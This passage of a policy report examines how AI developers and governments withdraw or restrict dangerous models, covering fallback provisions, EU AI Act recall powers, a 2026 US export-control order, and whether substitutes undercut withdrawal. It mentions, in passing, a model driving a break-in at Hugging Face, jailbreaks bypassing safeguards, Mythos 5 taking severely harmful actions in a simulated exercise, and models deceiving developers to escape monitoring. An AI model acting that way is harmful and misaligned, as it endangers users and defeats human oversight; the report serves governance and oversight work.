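| Partners | How the steps apply on cloud platforms and to trusted users | Anthropic (2025) had to document safeguards in partners' systems |
| Open weights | What the company tests before publication and whom it warns afterwards | OpenAI can review a model again before releasing its weights |
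| Practice | How often staff rehearse a withdrawal | Anthropic (2025) promised exercises but no schedule |
| Return | What must change before the model comes back, and who confirms it | Anthropic (2025) required its safeguards standard, without outside confirmation |
| Publication | When the public learns what happened | Anthropic (2026) reports notable changes to its safeguards, usually in the next Risk Report |

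Defining the trigger takes the most care, and the trigger can differ between steps. Credible signs of a dangerous ability would be enough to restrict that ability, but withdrawing the model would require stronger evidence or a failed restriction.

Deadlines limit how long the danger lasts while people argue about it. Suppose a company must restrict the dangerous ability within one day, and must switch the model off after seven days unless it can show that the restriction works. In the earlier worked example, suspension became the best option when the daily chance of disaster reached about 1 in 740, and a restriction removed 80% of the risk. At that daily chance, the risk of disaster over the seven days would be about 0.3% with the restriction and about 0.9% without it. If the company took seven months to decide and restricted nothing in the meantime, the risk would be about 25%.

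The provision should cover every version of the model, including fine-tuned versions and those on partner services. If the danger is misuse by strangers, trusted users might keep their access. But if the danger is the model's own reckless behavior, trusted users may face the greatest risk, so the company should not exempt them automatically.

Someone outside the company should be able to confirm that it met its deadlines. Amodei has proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could check when staff received the evidence and when the restriction took effect. The public usually learns those dates only from the company.

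A complete fallback provision also needs rules that stop the developer from easily removing it. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it can drop a commitment on the same day it announces the change. It could instead give 90 days' notice before weakening a fallback provision, and keep applying the original provision to every model it released while that provision was in force.

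## What governments can order

A developer can't drop a legal duty the way it can drop a promise from its own safety framework. In the European Union, regulators can require a developer to take a general-purpose AI model off the market. The United States has no law written for that purpose, so in June 2026 officials used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

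*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, distinguishes withdrawal from recall. A withdrawal aims to stop suppliers from offering an AI system on the EU market. A recall aims to get a system back from the organisations already using it, take it out of service or disable it.

Withdrawing a hosted model is almost the same as recalling it, because a developer that stops answering requests cuts off new and existing users together. A developer could withdraw an open-weight model by removing its files from public sites, but a recall would mean disabling copies the developer can't reach. Because a recall is defined by its aim, a developer might satisfy a recall order just by asking people to delete their copies. Both definitions also refer to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, while the Commission's power applies to the models inside them, so a court may have to decide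 how well the definitions fit.

The Act covers only the EU market. A developer could obey an order by blocking European users while continuing to sell the model elsewhere. An attacker in another country could then use it against a European hospital.

### How the Commission would order a withdrawal

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would normally work through five steps.

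1. **Gather information.** The office can demand documents from the developer. It prefers to start with informal talks, which the Commission calls its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).
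2. **Evaluate the model.** Under *Article 92*, the office can test a model if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, a large-scale danger specific to the most capable models. A warning from the Act's panel of 60 independent scientists can prompt such a test.
3. **Negotiate.** The office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.
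4. **Request a measure.** Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".
5. **Impose a fine.** The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request.

The testers can get unusually deep access. Under procedural rules adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers were doing. Outside testers could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and these powers should help the office avoid the same problem.

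Read literally, Article 93 sets the lowest standard of proof for the most severe measure. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall doesn't repeat this condition, so those measures need only meet the general requirement of being "necessary and appropriate". In practice the Commission would want an evaluation anyway, because the developer could challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice, which can review every Commission decision under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out.

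The developer also has a right to be heard. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that developers get the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks. Under that law, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases, it can act without waiting.

### Urgent orders and fines

The July rules let the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the evidence so far points to a breach of the Act by the developer (a prima facie finding).

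A model could turn out to be dangerous even though its developer had followed the rules. Such cases are probably rare, because developers of the most capable models have a continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a developer that left a known danger unaddressed would be in breach of it. A developer might have a stronger case against the rule itself. The Act empowered the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, and a developer could argue that a power to block a model is more than a procedure.

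Under *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. Three percent of annual revenue is about 11 days' revenue, so if a developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, all of it from one model, the maximum fine would equal about 55 days of EU sales. If the withdrawal lasted longer than that, defying the request would cost less than obeying it, at least if the Commission could fine the company only once. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which would make continued defiance more expensive, but sets no rate for them.

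### How the EU has used its powers so far

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the procedural rules followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 are exempt from full enforcement until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Older models are usually weaker, but the exemption could matter if users improved one enough to give it a dangerous ability.

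The Commission has not publicly asked any developer to withdraw a model. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August. After the summer's hacking incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still studying the replies and could open formal proceedings in December or January.

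Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. That exclusion may cover the unreleased model that drove the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is harder to apply to a model already on the market.

The nearest precedent, the EU's Digital Services Act, suggests that the ordinary route will be slow. Christoph (2026) compares it with the AI Act in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Digital Services Act's rules for the largest online platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

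### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must identify a model's systemic risks before releasing or significantly updating it, and decide whether those risks are acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, they must take whatever steps are needed, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. They must then assess the risks again before going ahead.

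This comes closer to a fallback provision than most companies' own frameworks do, because withdrawal and recall can apply only to a model already on the market. Anthropic removed the withdrawal step from its own policy in February 2026, but as a signatory it still has a version of that commitment in Europe. The weakness is that the developer sets the standard for what is acceptable and judges whether its model meets it. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, but only after it learns of the problem.

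### The export-control order of June 2026

The Commerce Department has not published the order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so outsiders have to infer its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act is the department's main law for controlling exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

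Under this law, Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers call the notice an "is informed" letter. The company must comply as soon as it receives the letter, and Commerce doesn't have to issue a public rule or hold a hearing first. Commerce has often sent such letters to American chip companies about sales to particular Chinese customers, and has sometimes followed them with public restrictions.

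The June order covered foreigners in general instead of named customers, and it applied to models not previously under export controls. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warns that a business could breach such an order without anyone logging in to the model, for instance if an internal tool automatically forwarded a foreign employee's request to it.

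Critics have raised several legal objections:

- **Using a hosted model may not be an export.** A customer abroad receives answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Commerce's earlier guidance on cloud computing treated access to computing power as a service outside the export rules.
- **The danger may not fit the power.** If Commerce relied on its authority over weapons of mass destruction, a technique for finding software flaws is an awkward fit. Without the text of the order, nobody can tell whether it relied on something else.
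- **The order may have singled out one company.** Just Security notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk. Commerce could answer this by publishing its reasons and explaining whether other companies' models had the same weakness.
- **Courts have little room to intervene.** Congress exempted decisions under the export law from the usual review of whether an agency acted reasonably. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

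The objection about hosted models matters most, because a court that accepted it would take away the government's quickest way to stop one. Export controls also work poorly for open-weight models, since they generally don't apply to software that anyone can freely download. The Commerce Department could do little once a developer had published the weights.

### What California and New York require

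California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company would respond to a critical safety incident. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

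Most incidents are reportable only if someone has been hurt. For example, a loss of control must have caused death or injury. However, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable even if no one was hurt. A developer that only discovers a dangerous ability in a released model may have nothing to report under this rule.

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law, but its reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. The act takes effect in January 2027 and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no such ban.

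Neither law lets officials order a company to withdraw a model. At most, they can fine a company that breaks its published promise to withdraw one.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it. The requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so it would not have applied to downloaded weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, not by how people used them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that members of Congress revived the idea after the Hugging Face break-in, proposing that developers should have a "kill switch" for severe risks. This would add little for hosted models, since developers can already switch them off,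 and it is harder to decide when they must do so.

### Voluntary accords and a lawsuit

The agreements of late 2026 don't solve that problem. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed under a White House accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor might notice that a released model's safeguards had failed, but the accord is voluntary and gives no official the power to withdraw the model. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call in November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web.

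California's lawsuit against OpenAI could in principle lead to limits on a model, because courts can order a losing defendant to change its conduct as well as pay. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case would probably take years, and the attack began in a test, which makes it an indirect basis for restricting a product on sale.

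### How recalls work for cars, drugs and aircraft

For decades, regulators of older products have dealt with the same problems of proving a fault, tracing products and getting them back. The table compares US practice for those products with the rules for AI models.

| Product | Who must prove what | How anyone finds the units | How the product returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | The maker certifies its own cars; the regulator must show a safety defect to force a recall | Identification numbers and registration records | Dealers repair each car |
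| Drugs | The maker proves safety and effectiveness before sale; the regulator needs evidence to withdraw approval | Batch numbers and pharmacy records | The maker supplies sound batches or wins approval again |
| Aircraft | The maker proves the design meets set standards; the regulator can ground it after finding it unsafe | Registration and serial numbers | The regulator approves a repair, and airlines apply it to each aircraft |
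| AI models in the EU | The developer assesses its own risks; the Commission must justify a measure | Accounts for hosted models; no register of downloaded copies | Article 93 sets no procedure |
| AI models under the June 2026 US order | Commerce published no standard | Accounts, which did not reliably show nationality | Commerce lifted the order by letter |

The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX shows how aircraft regulation works in an emergency. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, when new evidence pointed to similarities between the accidents but investigators had not yet established the cause. Airlines knew the location of all 387 planes in service worldwide.

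The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 616 days. During that time, Boeing rewrote the flight-control software, and the FAA published the proposed repairs for 45 days of public comment, so anyone could read what had to change and check whether it had. Airlines still had to modify each aircraft and retrain their pilots before it could carry passengers again.

The order against Fable 5 came just as quickly but lasted only 18 days, and Commerce published no conditions for the model's return. The 737 MAX grounding lasted longer partly because mechanics had to work on the planes one at a time, whereas Anthropic could install a new classifier once for all its users. But a review as thorough as the 737 MAX's could take too long for an AI model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a 616-day suspension would outlast several generations of models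 and amount to permanent withdrawal.

### Fast secret orders or published criteria

The best argument for an order like June's is that delay is dangerous. In the earlier worked example, suspending the model became the best option when the daily chance of disaster reached about 1 in 740. At that rate, the chance of disaster during a hearing period of ten working days, or two weeks, would be about 1.9%. A government facing such a risk should be able to stop the model first and hear the developer afterwards. Both the American order and the EU's interim measures allow this.

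Officials can justify withholding the details of a jailbreak, which would help attackers, but not the standard they applied. Other developers can't check their models against a standard they haven't seen, and customers can't judge how likely another shutdown is. In June, Anthropic tested competitors' models and found that they could produce the same results as the bypass. If officials had published their standard, they would have had to explain why those models stayed on sale, or act against them too.

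Published criteria can't cover every danger in advance, and a developer could tune a model to score just below a known limit. A law could deal with this by also giving officials a general power to act on unforeseen threats, provided they had to explain each use of it.

US drug law already combines speed with a fair procedure. The health secretary can suspend a drug's approval at once on finding that it is an imminent hazard to the public. The secretary can't delegate this decision and must offer the maker an expedited hearing. The government used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug linked to fatal build-ups of acid in the blood.

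A similar rule for AI could let an emergency order take effect immediately but expire after 14 days unless the government renewed it and published its reasons. Under that rule, officials would have had to justify the June order again on the 26th, the day they began letting Mythos 5 return. The EU's July rules set no maximum length for interim measures.

An expiry date also requires a regulator that can produce evidence in two weeks. Soares reported that the AI Office had 145 staff when the EU's powers took effect, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. If the testers can't finish in time, officials must either let a possibly dangerous model return or renew the order without knowing whether it is still needed.

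## Whether withdrawal reduces risk when similar models remain

When a developer or government withdraws a model, people misusing it may switch to another. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic reported that less capable models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had found, including Kimi K2.7, which was free to download. If that was right, suspending Fable 5 protected hardly anyone from that technique. Developers also use this reasoning more broadly to explain why they might keep a risky model in service while competitors offer similar ones.

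### How much harm a withdrawal removes

Withdrawing a model removes only its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from other models and tools. Let *H* be the expected harm from people misusing the model. After a withdrawal, a share *s* of them switch to a substitute and the rest give up. If the substitute is *q* times as useful to those who switch, they still cause an expected harm of *sqH*, so the withdrawal removes *H*(1 − *sq*).

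If 80% of misusers switch to a substitute that is 90% as useful, the withdrawal removes 28% of the harm (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). These values, like those in the table, are invented for illustration.

| Substitute | *s* | *q* | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as useful and easy to find | 0.8 | 0.9 | Falls by 28% |
| Much less useful and awkward to run | 0.5 | 0.4 | Falls by 80% |
| More useful, because its safeguards are weaker | 0.8 | 1.25 | None |
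| Much more useful, because it has no safeguards | 0.8 | 1.5 | Rises by 20% |

*q* depends on safeguards as well as ability. A less capable model can be more useful to an attacker if it answers questions that the withdrawn model usually refused. Withdrawal increases harm whenever *q* is greater than 1/*s*, which is 1.25 if 80% of misusers switch. The developer also can no longer monitor misusers who move from its hosted model to a downloaded one.

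An average can hide large differences between attackers. Suppose a skilled team causes 60% of the harm and has a good substitute (*s* and *q* are both 0.95). Amateurs cause the other 40%, but many give up after the withdrawal and the rest get less from the substitute (*s* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.7). The withdrawal removes about 10% of the team's harm and 72% of the amateurs', or 35% overall. Withdrawal should therefore work better against dangers that come mainly from amateurs, such as the standard biological example, than against state-backed hackers.

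### What developers have written about competitors

Anthropic's original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions because of another developer only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund trace how the second version broadened this exception. By 2025, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

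This footnote could have cancelled the promise to withdraw a dangerous model, because that promise applied only to models that lacked the required safeguards.

The 2026 policy has no such footnote because Anthropic based the whole document on the same concern, that if a careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets stricter conditions than Anthropic's footnote. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported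 that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

Competitors can influence OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause, because its safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The clause may change, since OpenAI began rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

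In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended its safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Under the framework Meta published that month, a model could reach the highest level of risk only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, so a model that merely matched existing ones could not reach that level.

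### The case against acting alone

The most detailed defence of Anthropic's position comes from Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite. He thinks it is too optimistic to call competition between AI companies a prisoner's dilemma, as people often do, because that assumes all of them would prefer to slow down together but each fears that the others will carry on. He argues that some companies close behind the leaders would see another developer's pause as an opportunity, so a good example would not persuade them to stop.

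Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alarm governments into acting. A company may go through a long period when it can no longer show that a model is safe but can't convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could not make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after considerable effort, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that if a company paused during such a period, outsiders would think it was raising a false alarm.

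Events since February have tested part of this argument. OpenAI cancelled a release and paused some training in September, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, so two leading competitors were willing to hold back. Neither stopped for long enough to settle whether restraint by one company encourages restraint by others, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

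Karnofsky is writing about pausing development. The doubt about substitutes applies just as much to withdrawing one product, but the fear of falling behind applies much less.

### Replies to the argument

Marginal risk is the right measure of what one developer can achieve by withdrawing a model alone, but it can greatly understate what several developers could achieve together. Suppose five developers offer equally dangerous models, and each model accounts for a fifth of the total harm. If one developer withdraws its model, 95% of its misusers switch to the other four and cause as much harm as before. The withdrawal removes 5% of a fifth, or 1% of the total. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds only 1%, even though the five models together cause all of the harm.

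Every developer can make the same excuse. If two careful companies adopted OpenAI's clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of a reckless third company. Williams and Freund also warn that a company relying on such an exception has an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. They expect that other companies may cite Anthropic's rewrite to justify weakening their own commitments.

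Judging each new model against those already on sale can also let the accepted level of risk rise over time. If every new model may be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one on sale, ten successive releases can raise that level about 2.6-fold (1.1¹⁰). A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic suggests using the best models of 2023 for novel weapons of these types. With a fixed baseline, a competitor's new release can't change whether a model crosses a threshold, although it may still affect which safeguards the company chooses.

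**Substitutes may be worse, more expensive or slower to adopt.** An attacker who has spent weeks developing a jailbreak for one model may need a new jailbreak for another. A large open-weight model needs expensive hardware or a host willing to run it. Resellers may supply a weaker model than the customer paid for. These obstacles deter casual misusers most, because a well-funded group can pay for hardware and test several models in advance.

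Withdrawing a model that leads the field gives defenders time, because no substitute is as good at first. Suppose 80% of misusers switch to the best substitute, which is 30% as useful to them for the first three months and 90% as useful after that. The withdrawal then removes 76% of the harm for the first three months and 28% for the rest of the year, an average of 40%. The benefit is larger than this average if defenders use the early months to repair the software that attackers would have targeted.

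OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period when advances in AI may favour defenders, before strong hacking abilities become widely available. Limiting a model to vetted security teams makes better use of this period than switching it off for everyone.

**Withdrawal sets a precedent.** A developer that withdraws a model shows that a company can survive it, and customers and officials can then ask competitors why similar models are still on sale. The risk of crying wolf, which worries Karnofsky, limits this benefit. A withdrawal with published evidence is a useful precedent even if competitors ignore it at first, but one that the developer can't explain, or reverses within days under pressure, might make the next developer less willing to act.

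**Withdrawing a model that misbehaves on its own can reduce harm even when similar models remain available.** Someone who wants to attack a hospital looks for whichever model will help, but a programmer whose agent has deleted files by mistake looks for one that won't do it again. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If every user who faced that situation moved to one of the newer models, such actions would fall by about 63%. The benefit would disappear if the replacement had the same fault, which is more likely when it comes from the same developer and similar training. The availability of competitors' models is therefore a weak argument against withdrawing a model for recklessness, but the developer should test the replacement for the same behaviour.

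### Evidence on substitution

Withdrawing a model can reduce risk only until a comparable open-weight model is available, because nobody can withdraw open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate predates the leading models of 2026 and measures general ability, so the gap in biology or hacking could be longer or shorter. If the three-month gap still held, a developer that discovered a danger two months after release would have about one month before people could download something comparable.

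Kimi K2.7's success in June 2026 is more recent but provides little evidence about the gap, because many models could find the flaws it found. A better test would use tasks that only the newest models can complete. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking, defined as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's older models were therefore not full substitutes for Astra in September, although a competitor's model might have been.

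There is less evidence about how misusers behave. Anthropic reported that MiniMax, one of the Chinese companies that trained models on Claude's answers, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. An organised group can therefore change models quickly, at least when the new one is better and comes from the same supplier, but this case doesn't show how many people would move to a worse model from another company, or how many amateurs would give up.

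Research on other products suggests that both *s* and *q* vary widely:

- **Methamphetamine.** In 1995 the US government shut down two large suppliers of the chemicals used to make the drug. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price tripled, purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions fell by half. The price was back to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions had nearly recovered within 18.
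- **OxyContin.** In 2010 the maker of this opioid painkiller replaced it with a version that was harder to crush and inject. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, attributed a substantial share of the later rise in heroin deaths to the change. People had moved to something more dangerous, as in the last row of the table.
- **Local crime.** Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and street lighting. They found signs that crime had moved elsewhere in 26% of their observations, and signs that nearby areas had also become safer in 27%.

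The drug cases are closer to AI than the local crime studies. A burglar may know only one neighbourhood, whereas changing to another hosted model can take minutes. Even so, the methamphetamine case supports the argument about gaining time, since a shortage of only months still kept many people out of hospital. The OxyContin case gives a developer reason to identify the likely substitute before withdrawing a model. If misusers would move to an unmonitored model with no safeguards, a restriction that keeps them on a monitored service may do more good than withdrawal.

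### Withdrawing similar models together

An obvious remedy in the five-developer example is for all five to act at once. A developer that found a dangerous ability in its own model could privately send the test to competitors with similar models, and every company whose model failed would restrict the ability on the same day. If this left only an older open-weight model that was 40% as useful, and 60% of misusers switched to it, the joint restriction would remove 76% of the harm, compared with 28% when one developer acted alone in the first example.

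Companies would need to agree on the test and the deadline in advance, because a competitor has a strong incentive to question a warning that costs it money. They would also have to share details of the danger without helping attackers. An agreement between competitors to stop selling a product may break competition law unless a government approves it, so a company's lawyers might delay an urgent decision.

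Several proposals in 2026 called for coordination, though mainly over new models:

- In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which notes that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development deliberately.
- In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that a joint safety plan might be coming soon, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*.
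- In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as described by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.
- A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers show their safeguards are adequate at each agreed threshold before going further. OpenAI did not specify the first threshold.

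A shared limit on new models would help indirectly by slowing the arrival of substitutes, but companies would still need another way to decide when to withdraw a model already in use. Perplexity can indicate that a model has become more capable, but it can't be used to detect that someone has broken an older model's safeguards.

A shared severity scale for jailbreaks could help companies coordinate a joint withdrawal by giving them a way to agree on how serious a failure is. But Anthropic's draft scale compares each jailbreak with existing tools, so if two models had the same dangerous weakness, a jailbreak of either could score low because the other model was available. Companies could avoid this by also scoring the affected models as a group against what people could do without any of them.

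### Checking claims about marginal risk

Until companies can act together, someone independent of the product team should check any claim that a model adds little risk. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report if an argument about marginal risk played a major part in a decision to go ahead.

If Anthropic judges that the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify its decision, it must also explain four things:

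1. How its models and safeguards compare with competitors'.
2. How that comparison affected its assessment.
3. What benefits come from keeping its existing models or building better ones.
4. What it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

These rules cover existing models, so they could apply to a decision to leave a dangerous model in service. They make it harder for Anthropic to rely on the availability of similar models without disclosing that reasoning, and outsiders could check the published comparison. But Anthropic decides whether the overall risk is high. The board also shares the company's interest in revenue, so the trust's approval is a more valuable check than the board's.

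In the same policy, Anthropic promises stronger action in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does. Neither promise applies when several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless, which is when a developer is most likely to argue that acting alone would achieve nothing.

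### Common rules

Regulation could cover this gap by binding the careless company too. Anthropic recommends that independent bodies decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models and whether that case is good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards so that developers don't benefit from the weakest one. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, campaign harder for such rules. Anthropic's support for regulation is the best available test of whether it believes that no company can safely act alone or is using that argument as an excuse.

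A common rule could define a dangerous ability and require every hosted model that has it to meet the same standard. Regulators investigating one model would then have to test its competitors too. This would take more staff, but it would avoid sending misusers from a restricted model to an identical unrestricted one. The rule should also cover companies that host open-weight models. OpenAI has called for security requirements on these hosts as well as on developers, but requiring a host to secure its computers would not make it stop serving a dangerous model.

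Even rules that bound every host in the United States and Europe would not reach services elsewhere or copies on people's own machines. The best model still available from those sources would become the new substitute, and the benefit of the rules would depend on how much less capable it was than the models they covered.
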